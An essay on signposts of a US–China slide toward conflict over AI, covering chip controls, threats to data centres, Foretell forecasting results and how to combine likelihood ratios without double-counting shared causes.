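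State custody would mean that a government controlled who entered a laboratory, what the laboratory trained and whether it could release the result. Grants, military contracts and security advice fall well short of that. Two Moonshots suggests that a company might ask for help itself, or that a government might step in because a model had become dangerous to its own public. State custody would be a stronger sign of a slide toward conflict if soldiers replaced private guards and officials invoked wartime powers. A move to state custody could be hard to notice in China, because the state already has more control over AI companies there.

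In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right about the research, but he could not tell from the silence when or against whom anyone would use the weapon. AI companies have more ordinary reasons for secrecy. OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. But if several rival companies stopped publishing in the same week, or Chinese developers withdrew their freely downloadable models together, that would suggest a government order.

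Public threats are easiest to count. No American or Chinese official appears to have publicly threatened to attack a named AI facility of the other country from 2022 to early December 2026. With the correction used for the other signs, the probability of such a threat in a managed year is 1 in 7 (14%). If half of all slides toward conflict would include one, a threat is 3.5 times as likely in a slide as in a managed year, and would raise a 5% estimate of a slide to about 16%. The true ratio could be higher, because five years are too few to show how rare such threats are.

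The demand attached to a threat would be the best clue to its motive. Iran threatened Stargate to protect its own power plants, not because of what OpenAI might build there. Similarly, a Chinese threat to target a data centre if Washington defended Taiwan would be about Taiwan, while a demand to stop training a particular model would be about AI. Threats may also come too late to serve as a warning, since Iran's video threatening Stargate appeared a month after the first strikes on Amazon facilities.

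If one government were confirmed to have sabotaged the other's AI facility to slow its AI progress, that would already be a conflict over AI, so it could warn only of further attacks. Sabotage would be hard to confirm because data centres fail for many reasons. In September 2025, for example, a battery fire at a government site in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 public computer systems. An accusation would deserve more weight if the accusing government published technical evidence and allied agencies independently reached the same conclusion.

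### What only intelligence services would see

Most early steps toward an attack on an AI project would be secret. Training runs often go wrong without interference, so the owner of a sabotaged model might blame its own engineers. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, became public in June 2010, but it took two more years for journalists to report in detail that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has officially admitted doing so.

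Intelligence services might also see target lists, reconnaissance of power lines and orders to prepare a strike, and they occasionally publish such findings. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had gained access to energy, water and other networks so that they could disrupt them in a major crisis or war with the United States. The hackers might use the same access to cut power to a data centre, but Taiwan is a likelier cause of such a crisis or war than AI.

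Even visible damage can be hard to assess from public reports. The investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes, according to the German broadcaster DW. A government that had lost an important training centre would have a stronger reason to hide the damage, since admitting it would help the attacker decide whether to strike again. Satellite images could reveal a burned building within days, but they could not show whether a copy of the model survived on another computer.

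## How the signposts compare and what they show together

Each of the six kinds of sign has a routine form, which appears in most years of managed rivalry and is weak evidence of a slide toward conflict. Each also has at least one rarer form that would be much stronger evidence. The table gives an example of each. All its likelihood ratios are illustrative. Those marked "at most" are upper limits from counts covering only five years, and the others rest partly or wholly on guesses.

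| Kind of sign | Discrimination (likelihood ratio) | Lead time | Cost of faking | Other causes | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | New rule: at most 1.2. All truce suspensions lapse with no talks or offer: about 3 | Months to many years | Fairly high, but companies pay most of it | Loopholes, lobbying, trade bargaining | Very good for rules, poor for letters to companies |
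| Official AI talks | Suspension: at most 1.75. No reply on any channel during an incident: about 5 | Unclear for a suspension, days for silence | Low | Taiwan, new officials, trade disputes | Good for meetings, poor for content |
| Exercises around Taiwan | Large announced drill: at most 1.4. Halt to military discharges: about 5.5 | Unreliable for a drill, 6–12 months for a halt | Fairly high, but the PLA wants the training anyway | Taiwanese politics, training calendar | Good near Taiwan, poor on the mainland |
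| Espionage prosecutions | New case: at most 1.2. Reciprocal detentions: about 3 | Little or none, since most cases concern past years | Low when suspects are abroad | Investigators' priorities, court dates | Good in the US, poor in China |
| Rhetoric | Speech about winning the race: at most 1.2. Formal threat over an AI programme: about 5 | Three to eight weeks before three of China's wars | Low if vague, higher for an explicit threat | Budgets, elections, lobbying | Very good |
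| AI facilities | Hardening: about 1.3. Threat against a named site: about 3.5 | Months to years for hardening, days or none for a threat | Low for netting, high for burial | Other wars, terrorism, insurance | Good for large works |

Export controls and chip-smuggling cases mostly measure how hard the two countries are competing. Both can increase while relations improve, as they did in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times. Bans on a rival's software work the same way. Tao (2026) reports in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* that, days before an internet conference in China in early November, Washington ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Microsoft had already made one of DeepSeek's models available to its customers.

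Rhetoric and prosecutions follow domestic politics most closely, because politicians want votes and money, and prosecutors choose which cases to bring. Suspended talks and vague threats are the easiest signs to fake. Friendly meetings also take little effort, so a government planning an attack could keep holding them.

The signs with the highest ratios often come too late. By the time messages go unanswered during an AI incident, or one country has sabotaged the other's data centre, there may be only days left to act, or none. A halt to discharges from China's military is an exception, with a fairly high ratio and months of warning, but it would point to an invasion of Taiwan. None of the signs in the table gives both strong and early warning of an attack meant to stop a rival's AI progress.

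### From scenarios to questions with answers

A list of signs is useful only if people can later agree on whether each one appeared. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, a formally complete forecast states an outcome, a likelihood and a timeframe. Scenarios such as "a slide toward conflict" usually lack at least one of these. CSET's Foretell project tried to connect scenarios with forecasts by breaking large scenarios into small questions that about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, could answer.

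In June 2020, Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, described three ways that US–China tensions and the AI industry might develop:

- Domestic & Securitized: tensions rise, the economy stays weak, and AI companies depend more on defence money.
- Virtually Integrated: tensions ease, companies hire remote workers around the world, and the AI industry booms.
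- Tense Economic-Security Balance: tensions rise and the industry booms anyway, so trade and security constantly pull policy in different directions.

They left out a fourth world, with low tensions and a declining AI industry, as unlikely.

*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) used several predictors for each scenario, such as "increasing U.S.-China tensions", and metrics for each predictor. Its four metrics for tensions were trade in goods, the percentage of American O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese citizens, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China, and how often Japanese fighters took off to meet Chinese aircraft.

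These metrics have different units, so the project converted each forecast into a "trend departure":

trend departure = (forecast − projection from past data) ÷ width of the projection's 95% range

For 2020, past data projected US–China trade of $635 billion, with a range $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, a departure of −0.8 when the gap from the projection is divided by the width of the range. Actual trade was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5. This measure is useful because events that continue a trend don't count as departures, however dramatic they look. Someone applying it to Chinese flights near Taiwan would compare each month's flights with a projection rather than with the last headline.

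In October 2020 the departures for the four tension metrics were 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for opinion and 0 for the Japanese flights, where positive values mean movement toward more tension. Their simple average is 0.6. If trade counts for half and the flights for a tenth, the average rises to 0.8, so the choice of weights matters even when nobody disputes the data. Page and colleagues did not calculate a single score for each scenario because, with so few metrics, doing so would have magnified errors without adding insight.

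Rising tensions predicted both Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance, so they could be evidence against Virtually Integrated but could not distinguish between the other two. The project relied on metrics of commercial investment in AI to do that.

### What Foretell got right and wrong

In an early review of the first 16 metrics with known answers, CSET found that the crowd's average error was 0.28 on the trend-departure scale, against 0.54 for the projections. The crowd did better on nine metrics, worse on two, and tied on five. CSET advised caution because the sample was small and some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer.

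Forecasts that looked further ahead did worse. In October 2020 the crowd expected U.S.–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the simple projection of about $647 billion. Trade was more than $640 billion, so the projection was the better guide. The crowd's last forecast had given that outcome a 9% chance, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020). CSET later handed the project on, and its last host, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has closed, but an archive preserves the results.

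The crowd also underestimated how many Americans would view China unfavourably. In CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China*, it expected the share to be 68% in 2022 if Biden won the 2020 election. Biden won, and the share was over 80%. The crowd's last forecast put the chance of this at 14%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. residents will have an unfavorable view of China* (2020).

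These two metrics were supposed to measure the same thing, but trade recovered while opinion got worse. Opinion was the better guide to relations in the following years. Trade eventually fell too, with American imports from China dropping by nearly 30% and exports to China by about 26% in 2025 (Cal State Fullerton, 2026), but by then tariffs had made the tension obvious.

A correct forecast could also be misleading. The crowd gave a 64% chance that none of five leading Chinese chipmakers would face new American export controls in 2021, and none did, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020). Washington imposed its first broad chip controls in October 2022. The question covered only five named companies over one year, so it could not show that Washington would soon restrict whole categories of chips.

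By 2025 the world most closely resembled the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario, with a booming AI industry and a bitter trade clash. The investment metrics that should have pointed to this scenario did not do so early on. CSET's review, which predated the AI boom, found new funding for private technology companies below trend and job postings requiring machine learning slightly below trend. Foretell showed that a crowd can often predict a metric a few months ahead, but it did not establish that the metrics could predict a scenario five years ahead.

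Foretell's questions about war are useful for choosing a prior, but they also show how unstable a prior can be. In November 2020, the crowd put the chance of China invading Taiwan by the end of May 2021 at 5% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army invade Taiwan by May 31, 2021?*, 2020). The crowd's final forecast on a later question was 0.5% for a six-month period, a tenth of the earlier figure, even though that question covered more kinds of attack (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island*).

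The length of the period a question covers may also affect the answers. Page and Barker (2020), in *Forecasting Conflict in the South China Sea*, converted forecasts of a violent clash into a risk per day. A 10% forecast with 47 days left implies about 0.2% a day, whereas a 17% forecast for the first half of 2021 implies about 0.1%. The estimated daily risk fell when the question switched to the longer period. Page and Barker could not tell whether the crowd had become less worried or people exaggerate the risk in short periods. Anyone who starts from "5%" should therefore say what the figure refers to and what period it covers.

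### Scoring a question by what its answer would change

Foretell's experts chose metrics that seemed relevant, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure relevance. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that person's estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a revised probability at the end of each branch.

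The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk. The institute used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", the amount a person can expect to learn from its answer. This is given as a share of the person's starting uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is zero when someone is certain and highest when they put the probability at 50%.

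Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, but the best question in the study would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Opinions varied widely, and for every question at least one person expected to learn little or nothing. The study measured what people expected to learn, and nobody can yet check whether they were right.

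The same calculation is useful for comparing signposts. These invented figures assume a 5% prior:

| Sign | Chance in a slide | Chance in managed rivalry | Likelihood ratio | Uncertainty removed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and weak | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 2% |
| Dramatic and rare | 10% | 2% | 5 | 2% |
| Fairly strong and fairly common in slides | 50% | 9% | 5.5 | 13% |

The dramatic sign has a much higher ratio than the weak one, but an observer can expect to learn no more from watching for it, because it will probably never appear. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that their interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and people who list warning signs for war probably do the same. The best sign to watch has a high ratio and would also appear in a large share of slides toward conflict. The last row gives an example, with the same figures assumed earlier for a halt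 to military discharges.

*CruxBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models write informative questions, uses a rule that can also reveal biased reading of the news. Before the answer to a question is known, the current estimate must equal the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by their chances. With the common sign in the table, an observer has a 41% chance of moving from 5% to about 7% and a 59% chance of moving to about 3%, which averages 5%. Someone whose estimate rises after every alarming headline but never falls after a quiet month breaks this rule.

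An event that serves as a warning sign can also change the outcome it points to. After the study came out, a reader objected that a visible AI accident might reduce the danger by leading governments to take it seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question and that different kinds of accident might have different effects. Crises between states can also lead governments to reduce the danger. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

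### Why signs cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose five signs appear, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, an observer can multiply the ratios:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6

If five signs are independent and each is 1.5 times as likely under a slide toward conflict as under managed rivalry, seeing all five raises a 5% estimate of a slide to about 29%. But if one cause produced all five, the last four add nothing to the first, and the estimate rises only to about 7%.

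Signs are "independent" here if, once we know whether a slide is under way, learning that one has appeared doesn't change the chance of another. The signs in the table seldom meet this condition. An angry Chinese reaction to a visit to Taiwan, for example, can produce cancelled talks, a military drill and harsh editorials in the same week, whether or not China is preparing for war.

Most real cases fall between the two extremes. Suppose two signs each appear in 60% of slides and 40% of managed rivalries. If they are independent, both appear in 36% of slides and 16% of managed rivalries, a ratio of 2.25. But if, once the first has appeared, the second follows in 80% of slides and 70% of managed rivalries, both appear in 48% of slides and 28% of managed rivalries, a ratio of about 1.7. The first sign alone has a ratio of 1.5, so the second adds only a little.

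The correct method is to ask how much more likely each new sign is in a slide than in managed rivalry, given the signs already seen. The number of judgements grows quickly as signs are added. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters to consider all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, and six signs would produce 64.

A simpler approach is to group signs by their probable cause and count each group once. With five signs of ratio 1.5, the result depends on the number of separate causes behind them:

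| Separate causes | Combined ratio | Estimate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 11% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 21% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 29% |

In Foretell's 2020 data, trade with China and the Chinese share of O visas both fell below their trends, while remote jobs for software engineers rose far above theirs. The pandemic probably contributed to all three, since Washington restricted travel from China early in 2020. Someone who treated the drops in trade and visas as separate evidence of hostility might have counted the pandemic's effects twice.

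### November 2026 as a whole

In November 2026 Washington tightened its chip controls and China sent more than 100 ships into the region, but Trump and Xi also met and kept the AI dialogue going. People who counted only some of these events could reach very different conclusions about whether the rivalry was being managed or sliding toward conflict.

A pessimist could list eight alarming events from around that month. As an illustration, the chip rule, the blacklisting of Megaspeed, the order to remove DeepSeek, China's protest and a threatening editorial might each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The naval drills and the launch of a missile from a Chinese submarine might each have a ratio of 1.4, and the lack of an announced round of AI talks a ratio of 1.5. Their product is about 7.3, which would raise a 5% estimate of a slide toward conflict to 28%.

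An optimist could list five reassuring events: the summit, progress on tariffs, the extended trade truce, China's decision to keep its mineral ban suspended, and the continuation of the AI dialogue. Counting each as a factor of 0.8 would lower the estimate from 5% to under 2%.

Each list counts some causes several times. The Nvidia scandal and the midterm elections probably explain much of the timing of the chip rule and the action against Megaspeed. The missile launch was part of the same drills as the ships. Among the reassuring signs, the two governments had discussed making AI cooperation a result of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that the summit also covered the trade truce, about $60 billion in tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. A single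 decision by both leaders to have a successful summit could explain all of this.

Grouping the events by cause leaves three main pieces of evidence. The next table shows the result, with illustrative low, middle and high values for each.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter controls and related enforcement | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Naval deployment | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Summit, truce and AI dialogue | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
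| Combined ratio | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| Estimate, starting from 1% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Estimate, starting from 5% | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| Estimate, starting from 20% | 11% | 24% | 43% |

The high values are defensible. Officials reported more than 100 Chinese ships at sea in only two of the five years from 2022 to 2026. With the usual correction for small samples, the chance of such a deployment in a managed year is 3 in 7, so the ratio could be as high as 2.3. The chip rule was also unusually broad because it covered data centres anywhere in the world. A summit may deserve no weight, because Japan in 1941 and Russia in 2022 kept talking until shortly before they attacked.

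But the middle values are more convincing. China extended the suspension of its mineral ban eight days after BIS filed the chip rule, instead of using the ban to retaliate. The PLA was also relatively quiet during the summit week. If Beijing routinely applies military pressure before a summit and eases it during the meeting, as Connell suspects, the deployment was part of the same bargaining as the summit, and its ratio should be closer to 1.

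The evidence from November 2026 therefore gave an observer little reason to revise their estimate. With the middle values, an estimate of 5% rises to 6%, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the 5% itself. We can also learn little from the result about a conflict over AI, because only the weaker of the two alarming pieces of evidence, the controls, had an obvious connection to AI.

### Sequences that would matter more than any single sign

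Signs with a common cause can be as informative together as independent signs, because the common cause may be a decision to prepare for war, which should produce many signs at once. How much they show together depends on whether an innocent cause would produce the same combination.

Suppose three signs each appear in 10% of managed rivalries, and all three appear together in 20% of slides toward conflict. If they coincide in managed rivalries only by chance, that happens in 0.1% of cases, so the combination is 200 times as likely in a slide. But if a large annual exercise produces all three signs in 5% of managed rivalries, the combination is only 4 times as likely in a slide. An observer who initially put the probability of a slide at 5% would raise it to 91% in the first case and 17% in the second. The figures are invented, but they show why an observer should look for combinations that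 no single exercise, election or trade dispute could explain.

The order of events can also help, because some preparations have to come before others. For an invasion of Taiwan, the most worrying sequence would be Culver's main signs: a halt to military discharges, then to regular training, then the seizure of civilian ships in several provinces, then the movement of blood and fuel to the coast. If the ships returned to civilian use after a few weeks, the estimated risk should fall again.

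A sequence that pointed to conflict over AI might instead begin with one government formally declaring that a particular AI programme in the other country threatened its survival and demanding that the programme stop. That government might then use emergency orders to take control of its own country's laboratories, and both governments might call their researchers home. A threat against a named data centre, or silence on the incident channel after a suspicious failure, would come near the end. Without the demand, the other steps could result from a dispute over Taiwan or an accident with an AI system. A few hackers could also carry out sabotage without any of these steps happening first.

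How each side responds to the other's last move is often more informative than the move itself. In autumn 2025 a broad American rule, Chinese retaliation and a tariff threat came within two weeks of one another, but a truce followed. A summit and an extended suspension followed the chip rule of November 2026. In a slide toward conflict, each response would make a settlement harder, for example if China answered a chip rule by permanently cutting off a vital mineral and Washington then began stopping ships to search for it.

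Some dangerous combinations of signposts would include good news. For example, if a government suddenly sounded friendlier while its ships kept loading troops and ammunition after an exercise should have ended, an innocent explanation would be hard to find.
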